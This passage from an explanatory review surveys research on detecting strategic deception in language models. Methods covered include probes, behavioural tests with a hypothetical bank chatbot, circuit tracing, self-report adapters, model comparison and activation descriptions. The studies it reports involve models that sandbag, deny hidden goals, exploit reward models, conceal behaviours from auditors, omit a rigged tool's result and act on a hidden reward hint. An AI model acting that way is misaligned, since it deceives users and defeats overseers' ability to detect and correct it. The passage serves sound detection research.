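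In a study of 2,000 probes, the wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the choice of factual statements for only 2.5%. The study also used instructions written for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and concealment. Choosing the best single probe raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.721, while choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797.

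The larger gain is biased upward because the researchers chose each specialised probe after seeing the results. When they tested the probes on new examples of each type of deception, the probe specialised for that type beat the original for 12 of the 16 types but was among the best three for only eight. Probes fitted to a dataset's own examples had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. In those nine, the activations therefore contained a linear signal for deception or for something that accompanied it.

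Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, examined why such a signal is hard to find. They fitted a probe to role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, where its AUROC was 0.606. They then reduced the activations to 100 principal components, the directions along which the role-playing examples varied most. A probe fitted to sandbagging examples in this smaller space reached 0.869, so the space did contain information that could be used to detect sandbagging.

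The researchers next searched for components that helped the role-play probe generalise. A probe that used only 14 of them, still fitted to role-playing examples, reached 0.832 on sandbagging. The full probe had apparently relied on features specific to role-playing, such as surface details of the scenarios, and given too little weight to features that the two kinds of deception shared.

The search used labelled examples of sandbagging, which developers wouldn't have for an unknown type of deception. When Yoo and Skapars instead had a language model choose components by describing what each seemed to represent, the AUROC on sandbagging rose only to 0.662. The same method worked much better for reports that concealed insider trading, raising the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881. For both kinds of deception, the original probe failed because it used the wrong direction, so these failures don't support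 premise 2.

### The same secret in the prompt and in the weights

A model prompted to deceive someone has to process that instruction and will probably encode what it means. If the deception comes from training, the weights might produce it without any such encoding. The argument from skill therefore implies that probes should do worse on these tests when the prompt doesn't supply the relevant proposition.

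Cooney and colleagues came close to testing this with a comparison. They trained Qwen models to treat the user as a woman or as a man, but to deny knowing the user's gender. A model trained on the female version uses feminine forms when it translates "I went to the bakery" into French, but when asked directly, it says it has no information about the user's gender. They also gave the original model the same secret in its prompt.

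The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 when the secret was in the prompt, but a median of 0.65 on the models trained to hide a fact or behaviour. Cooney and colleagues attribute the drop on the gender models to the training, because the probe worked well when a prompt produced the same behaviour. Goldowsky-Dill's type of probe performed at chance even when the secret was in the prompt, so training can't explain its failure.

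The argument from skill predicts the drop in the "Did you lie?" probe's accuracy but doesn't correctly explain it. Before denying that it knew the user's gender, the trained model wrote in its private reasoning that the user was female. Cooney and colleagues discarded replies whose reasoning didn't show the hidden belief, so the proposition was present even when the probe missed it.

Hollinsworth and colleagues later obtained much better results on the same trained models. They fitted probes to 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds. In nearly all of these, a false statement contradicts a fact contained in the conversation. They then tested whether the probes could distinguish a model's false denials of its own hidden goal from its true denials of goals it didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, and 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender models.

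Probes trained on facts stated in a conversation can therefore detect lies about something the model learned only through training. This supports the explanation that earlier probes had too little variety in their training data, although Hollinsworth and colleagues also used a more powerful probe, a small transformer that reads many layers and tokens. The probe wasn't clearly better than comparing how likely the model was to answer "yes" or "no" to "Did you respond truthfully?" This simpler method had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

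The eighth model had learned to do badly on mathematics questions in English and deny it. The probe's AUROC on its denials was only 0.63, but rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model doing this. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has this goal until it sees the example. If so, it resembles the ball players who have a false belief about how they catch a ball. But the model's skill does involve propositions, since in Cooney and colleagues' tests, the models trained this way reasoned explicitly about underperforming on 94% of new mathematics questions.

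The table groups the results by how the deception arose.

| Origin | Test | AUROC | Does the prompt supply the deception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Agents carrying out a hidden task (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | 0.987 | Yes |
| Role-played | True and false answers after the same character's prompt (*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*) | 0.325–0.901 for earlier probes, 0.976 for the new one | It supplies the character |
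| Triggered | The sleeper agent's flawed programs (MacDiarmid and colleagues) | 0.993 | It supplies only the trigger |
| Learned by imitation | Denials of hidden goals or behaviours (Cooney and colleagues; Hollinsworth and colleagues) | 0.75 for two earlier probes, 0.63–0.997 for newer ones | No |
| Learned because it was rewarded | Incorrect programs after RLHF (Wen and colleagues) | Little better than guessing | No |

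The results for instructed and rewarded deception fit the prediction, but they are weak evidence for it because the tests differ in many other ways. Probes are mostly trained on instructed deception, so they should do best on it even if the prediction is wrong. The sleeper agent's high score doesn't fit the prediction well, unless the probe was detecting the trigger.

The last row matters most for the argument because training can reward misleading replies that nobody has described to the model. It also has the least evidence. Wen and colleagues reported that their probe did badly after reinforcement learning that wasn't aimed at evading it, but their model may have been making mistakes rather than deceiving.

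Some Chinese models give false answers to politically sensitive questions. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes distinguished these from truthful answers with AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. The prompts didn't supply the falsehoods, so training presumably did. The models sometimes answered the same set of questions truthfully, which suggests they had the relevant facts. But the false and truthful answers differ in wording, so the probes might have detected an official tone instead of a belief.

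### Too few certain examples

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers can't yet validate a detector of strategic deception, because they have too few examples they can confidently label. Role-play is one source of doubt. In a scenario from Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered falsely that everything was secure, but it also described its posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. If the model was writing fiction, its false answer may not have been an attempt to deceive, since an author who writes a lying character isn't trying to deceive the reader.

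A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. But in the MASK scenarios, Gemini almost always dropped its character when they told it to stop role-playing. They conclude that Gemini may have come to believe it was Qwen, in which case its answer was false but not a lie.

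Some apparent lies are attempts to follow awkward instructions. In an early version of one Liars' Bench dataset, a user asks for a single-letter answer and says that a correct one will help him build a biological weapon. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then said the error was deliberate, which it wouldn't have done if it had been trying to deceive the user.

Ordinary labelling errors add to the problem. Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check the examples from Llama in a later version of this dataset. The checker disagreed with the dataset's answer in 13% of the examples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled as lies. The checker makes mistakes too, but if it is right in many of these cases, even a perfect detector would appear to fail on this dataset.

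Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by looking for statements the model knows are false. But Smith and colleagues point out that researchers would still have to establish what the model believes, and decide whether a statement the model makes while playing a role counts.

Smith and colleagues expect simpler forms of deception to rely on separate mechanisms. If they do, a probe's success on one kind of reflex would also be little evidence that it can detect another kind, or strategic deception. The large differences between Natarajan and colleagues' datasets fit this expectation, but Yoo and Skapars's results suggest that role-playing and sandbagging share some features. Neither study tests the expectation well, because both mostly used prompts that gave the model a role, an instruction or a reason to deceive.

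Cooney and colleagues point out that any attempt to collect better examples is circular. To show that a model is lying, researchers must show that it believes the opposite of what it says, and a method that shows this is already a kind of lie detector. So a test set can include only lies that some method can detect. It would leave out a model like the bank's chatbot if the chatbot's belief about fees showed up only as a pattern across many replies, with no internal state or private reasoning expressing it. A probe could get a perfect score on such a test set and still miss the chatbot.

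## How else could a skill for misleading people be found?

Even if no probe can detect a chatbot's skill at misleading people, researchers can look for it in the pattern of its replies. The simplest way is to vary the customer and see whether the replies change.

### A test with informed and uninformed customers

Smith and colleagues would test whether a whining dog is relying on its owner's beliefs by watching what it does when the owner is clearly sceptical. They recommend similar experiments on language models, in which researchers change the prompt and measure how the model's actions change.

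For the bank's chatbot, researchers could write conversations in which a customer asks whether to open a savings account with a monthly fee, and vary whether she already knows about the fee. They could put this information in the account record that the chatbot reads rather than in her messages. The record would show either that she opened the fee page this morning or that she never has. They would also vary whether she sounds calm or irritated, because a chatbot might react to her tone instead of her knowledge. With 200 conversations for each of the four combinations, chance would rarely shift a rate by more than about seven percentage points.

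The table gives invented figures for how often four different chatbots might mention the fee.

| Customer | Fixed habit | Reacts to tone | Hides the fee from those who don't know | Honest adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, hasn't seen the fee | 10% | 40% | 10% | 90% |
| Calm, has seen the fee | 10% | 40% | 70% | 50% |
| Irritated, hasn't seen the fee | 10% | 5% | 10% | 90% |
| Irritated, has seen the fee | 10% | 5% | 70% | 50% |

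The honest adviser and the third chatbot both adapt to what the customer knows, but in opposite directions. An honest adviser has the most reason to mention the fee to customers who haven't heard of it, while a deceptive adviser has the least reason to tell them.

The third chatbot might still have only a reflex tied to the entry about the fee page. Researchers could check by conveying the same knowledge in a new way, for instance having the customer say that her sister complains about what the account costs. A chatbot that adapts to many such cues has a skill by Ryle's standard.

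This test measures only what the chatbot does, so it would work even if the chatbot encoded no proposition about its method, but it can't show how the chatbot does it. Smith and colleagues' warnings about role-play and changed beliefs apply here too, because every variation is a new prompt.

Researchers must also know what to vary. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and then trained them not to confess. One behaviour is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. An AI investigator that could only chat with the model rarely discovered this, and tools that read or alter activations didn't help.

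Making the model write the user's next message did help. The model wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the investigator an idea of what to vary. With this tool, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated the search for explanations. Their system collects 30 replies to each of tens of thousands of prompts, and an investigator model flags unexpected behaviour. It then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short function in 26 of 30 replies when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". A complete investigation costs about one or two dollars.

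The system could look for misleading replies instead of unexpected ones, but the investigator would have to recognize them. The human judges in Wen and colleagues' study often approved convincing wrong answers, and an investigator model without the correct answers might do the same.

### Looking for the parts of deception

Angelou and Smith suggest dividing strategic deception into capabilities that researchers can study separately:

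- modelling the world, including what will happen after the model acts
- modelling itself, including how it was trained and whether it is in a test
- modelling the user's preferences, characteristics and state of mind
- pursuing a goal over a long period, which may require memory or reasoning about what future copies of the model will do
- hiding its reasoning from an overseer who reads what it writes.

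The parts of the skill might be readable when the whole is not. One reason is that a model can use the parts for many purposes, as the chess program does with its variables for pieces. Even an honest chatbot needs to track what a customer has understood.

The second, from Angelou and Smith, is that the parts occur much more often than deception itself. Researchers can collect examples of a model estimating what a user knows without waiting for it to deceive anyone. Angelou and Smith accept that some of the parts may also be tacit.

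Good evidence supports the part that concerns users. In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues used linear probes to read users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of a Llama 2 chat model. A model may encode more about a writer than it can report. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge bloggers' ages, the native languages of people who wrote essays in English, and the periods in which books were written.

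They asked each question in 32 ways, giving Qwen either the text or another model's descriptions of four to eight of Qwen's activations from reading it. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording. Its activations therefore seem to contain information about the writer that it doesn't use when asked directly, although the describing model may have inferred some of that information itself. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, was far more accurate from the text alone.

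A person's native language is a simpler matter than whether she knows about a fee, and an honest chatbot would encode both. However, researchers could combine a probe for one part of the skill with a check of what the chatbot says. If a probe indicated that a customer didn't know about the fee, and the chatbot recommended the account without mentioning it, a monitor could flag the reply. This would work even if the chatbot didn't represent that it was misleading her. It would also catch honest oversights, but a bank would presumably want to know about those.

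### Tracing a sum

Circuit tracing follows one computation from the prompt to the answer. Researchers replace parts of a model with a substitute whose units tend to correspond to recognisable features. They then estimate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next token, and draw the result as an attribution graph.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses two routes at once. One adds 36 to a number near 60 and estimates that the answer is about 92. The other works out that the answer ends in 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give the right answer, 95, which is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

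When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it said it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the one and added the tens. The graph shows no such procedure. Claude probably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but it had to learn to do the sums in its own way.

Circuit tracing can therefore reveal a method that the model doesn't describe, either internally or in its output. The routes encode propositions, such as that the answer ends in 5, but none of these has to describe the method. A graph of the bank's chatbot might show that features for a question about costs activate features for the prize draw.

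But the method often fails. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they saw only part of the computation, because the substitute doesn't reproduce the model exactly and the method doesn't explain why attention moves information from one position to another.

Tracing can still help show whether a suspicious reply was deceptive. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had given a different result.

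Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that this was a plan to deceive anyone by concealing the tool's output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while Claude read the question, and it outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 that came from the tool. Claude had apparently worked out the answer in advance and relied on it. Signs that it registered the discrepancy appeared only at the token where it gave the answer.

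But a graph explains only one reply to one prompt. If the chatbot avoided the subject of fees in a different way each time, researchers would have to trace many conversations and recognise for themselves what the graphs had in common, as a chess commentator does with discovered attacks.

### Asking the model

Claude was wrong about how it does addition, but a model might be better at reporting what it tends to do. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a behaviour without describing the behaviour. A model trained to choose risky options in economic decisions later described itself as risk-seeking, and one trained to write insecure code said that its code was insecure. Some models could also tell that they had a hidden trigger, but they usually couldn't say what it was.

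One of the trained behaviours involved manipulation. The model played a game in which it had to get the other player to say a secret word without letting her guess it, and it could later answer some questions about this aim. A bank's chatbot might similarly be able to report that it steers customers away from the topic of fees, which would be enough to alert the bank even if the chatbot couldn't explain how it does this. But Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Introspection Adapters* that such self-reports are unreliable without further training.

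A model can also explain a concept correctly but fail to apply it. Marina Mancoridis and colleagues call this "Potemkin understanding" in a 2025 paper of that name. When they asked GPT-4o about an ABAB rhyme scheme, it correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked about the word, answered that it didn't fit. The models in the study defined concepts correctly about 94% of the time but often failed to classify, produce or edit examples of them.

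These models resemble Ryle's chess player who can recite every maxim but still plays badly. If a bank's chatbot correctly defines a misleading omission, the bank can't conclude that the chatbot would avoid making one. Finding the concept in the chatbot's activations wouldn't show that it was skilled at misleading people, either.

Shenoy and colleagues tried to make self-reports more reliable. They gave hundreds of copies of a model different habits and trained a single add-on, which they call an introspection adapter, to make each copy describe its own habit. They could then attach the adapter to a new model.

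With the adapter, an AI investigator that could make ten guesses per model identified the hidden behaviours in AuditBench 59% of the time. The next-best tool in the same comparison reached 53%. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for a tool that has the model continue ordinary text, so the adapter's lead may be small. The adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

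The adapter was less successful with motives. One model had learned many habits that exploit supposed errors in reward models. Across 100 questions, it reported 16 of 52 such habits with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never reported trying to get a high score. The adapter also produces many false reports. When Shenoy and colleagues applied it to models that deliberately underperform, 33.0% of the answers reported underperformance, but so did 15.8% of the answers from models with other hidden behaviours. On the original model, many of the reported habits were false and came from the adapter's training.

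Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter mostly brings out information that the models already have. In one experiment, adding a single learned vector at one layer more than doubled how often a Qwen model described its habits. If they are right, a model that learns a habit from examples can also gain information that it can put into words, which counts against premise 2. But the researchers started with a sentence describing each habit, and produced most of the examples by giving that sentence to another copy of the model as an instruction. A habit that arose from customers' approval might not fit any short sentence as well.

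A model's self-report also doesn't have to come from introspection. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a change to the prompt would change their own behaviour. The models improved substantially, but a different model trained on the same data predicted their behaviour just as well. Training on open-ended explanations had mixed results. The explanations helped weaker models predict the trained model's behaviour but misled stronger ones with confident details that were often wrong.

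### Habits learned from descriptions and from examples

Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment comes close to comparing "knowing that" with "knowing how". They taught some models a behaviour with 40,000 documents describing it, and others with 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displayed it. If skills learned by practice leave fewer propositions that can be read from a model's internals, the second group should be harder to investigate with tools that rely on those internals.

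The results fit this prediction, at least among models given the milder of two kinds of training against confession. An investigator that could only chat identified 40.2% of the behaviours learned from documents, compared with an average of 46.9% when it had tools that read or alter activations. It identified about 34% of the behaviours learned from conversations, with or without these tools. After the stronger training, the tools made the investigator slightly worse at identifying both kinds of behaviour.

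However, Sheshadri and colleagues say that before the models were trained not to confess, they often readily admitted their behaviours when asked directly. This suggests that models can put what they learned from examples into words. The documents may just have made the relevant words easier to find with the tools, which would explain the difference without assuming that the other models lacked the propositions.

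### Comparing models before and after training

Researchers who have an earlier version of a model can compare the two versions to find what changed, without first choosing a proposition to look for. If training made the chatbot misleading, it must have changed the chatbot's activations on at least some conversations.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, fed 10,000 ordinary texts to a model before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they calculated

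difference = activations after fine-tuning − activations before

at the middle layer and averaged it over all the texts. They then checked which words each average difference favoured, and steered the fine-tuned model with it. A model trained on false facts about baking responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with baking instructions.

An AI investigator with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the fine-tuning as one that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. But Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces arise because all the training examples have something in common, such as a topic. Mixing in unrelated text mostly removed the traces. Training a chatbot on customers' approval of its advice about thousands of products might therefore leave no such trace.

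*Diff Mining* (2026) instead compares the scores the two models give to possible next tokens and collects the tokens that training made more likely. It found tokens related to the purpose of the fine-tuning even when that purpose was hidden among normal-looking data, including harder cases where an earlier method had failed. These methods can't all be ranked yet because, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out, several of them report scores that can't be compared.

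Comparing models' replies can miss the kind of assumption a misleading chatbot might make about its customers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested two such methods on a version of Gemma that had learned to assume its user was female. Neither method found the assumption; they found only that the replies had become shorter and worse. Such methods can't find a difference that doesn't appear in the replies they compare, and this assumption might affect only a few types of reply.

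Even a successful comparison doesn't reveal why a model changed. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found that a model's unusual response to questions that are politically sensitive in China came from its later training, but this didn't show that anyone had deliberately installed the behaviour. The paper also cautions that behaviours planted by researchers may be easier to find than those that arise naturally.

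### Describing activations in words

Another approach is to train a second model to translate activations into words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about another model's activations, such as whether a statement is true. They tested the oracles on 20 models that had each learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that looks inside a model. When models secretly followed encoded instructions, an oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier tool.

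The oracle was therefore wrong about the secret word in almost four out of five cases, and it often guessed without expressing any uncertainty. Like an overly powerful probe, an oracle might also reconstruct the text from the activations and draw its own conclusions. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training, but accuracy rose only marginally.

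Natural language autoencoders don't need a question. One model turns an activation vector h into a description, and another tries to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. Training rewards both models for making the reconstruction ĥ close to h, that is, for reducing

‖h − ĥ‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between their entries. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

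Descriptions don't require anyone to choose a label in advance, and they can include commands and plans as well as beliefs. But if no activation encodes a proposition about the chatbot's method, an accurate description can't include one.

The best results concern things that models don't say. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI investigator examined the same kind of reward-exploiting model that Shenoy and colleagues studied. Without access to the training data, it discovered the motive behind the model's habits 12% to 15% of the time with an autoencoder, compared with less than 3% with other tools.

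Descriptions also suggested that Claude suspected a test in 26% of the problems in a well-known programming benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Nobody can check these figures against what Claude believed. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that signs of suspicion became more common when they steered Claude towards the idea of a test, and generally less common when they made the tests more realistic.

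They also tested whether one description captured something Claude was using. They asked Claude for an odd number, but indicated in the system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's own activations. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often. This is good evidence that the description captured something like a belief about the reward.

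Other parts of the descriptions are invented. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims about the text Claude was reading, especially about details, and the rate stayed about the same during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that unsupported details increased with training, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. Researchers can easily check claims about the text, but they usually have no way to check claims about a model's reasoning.

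The descriptions are also poor at explaining behaviour that nobody planted. Karvonen and colleagues gave another model a conversation and asked whether a change to the prompt would change the reply. Oracles, autoencoders and a third tool that lists active features all failed to improve that model's predictions. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but when that part did cause the behaviour, they explicitly stated so in only 0.6% of cases.

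Bazzani and Mossing had a similar problem with wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They used descriptions to judge whether a misleading hint had caused each mistake. Neither longer training nor an improved autoencoder helped much. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

Planted secrets are easier to find because they often show up as something out of place, such as the word "moon" in a discussion of tax. The chatbot's evasions would involve only topics that belong in the conversation. A description might mention both the fee and the prize draw, but researchers would still have to change what the customer knew to find out whether the chatbot had brought up one to avoid the other.
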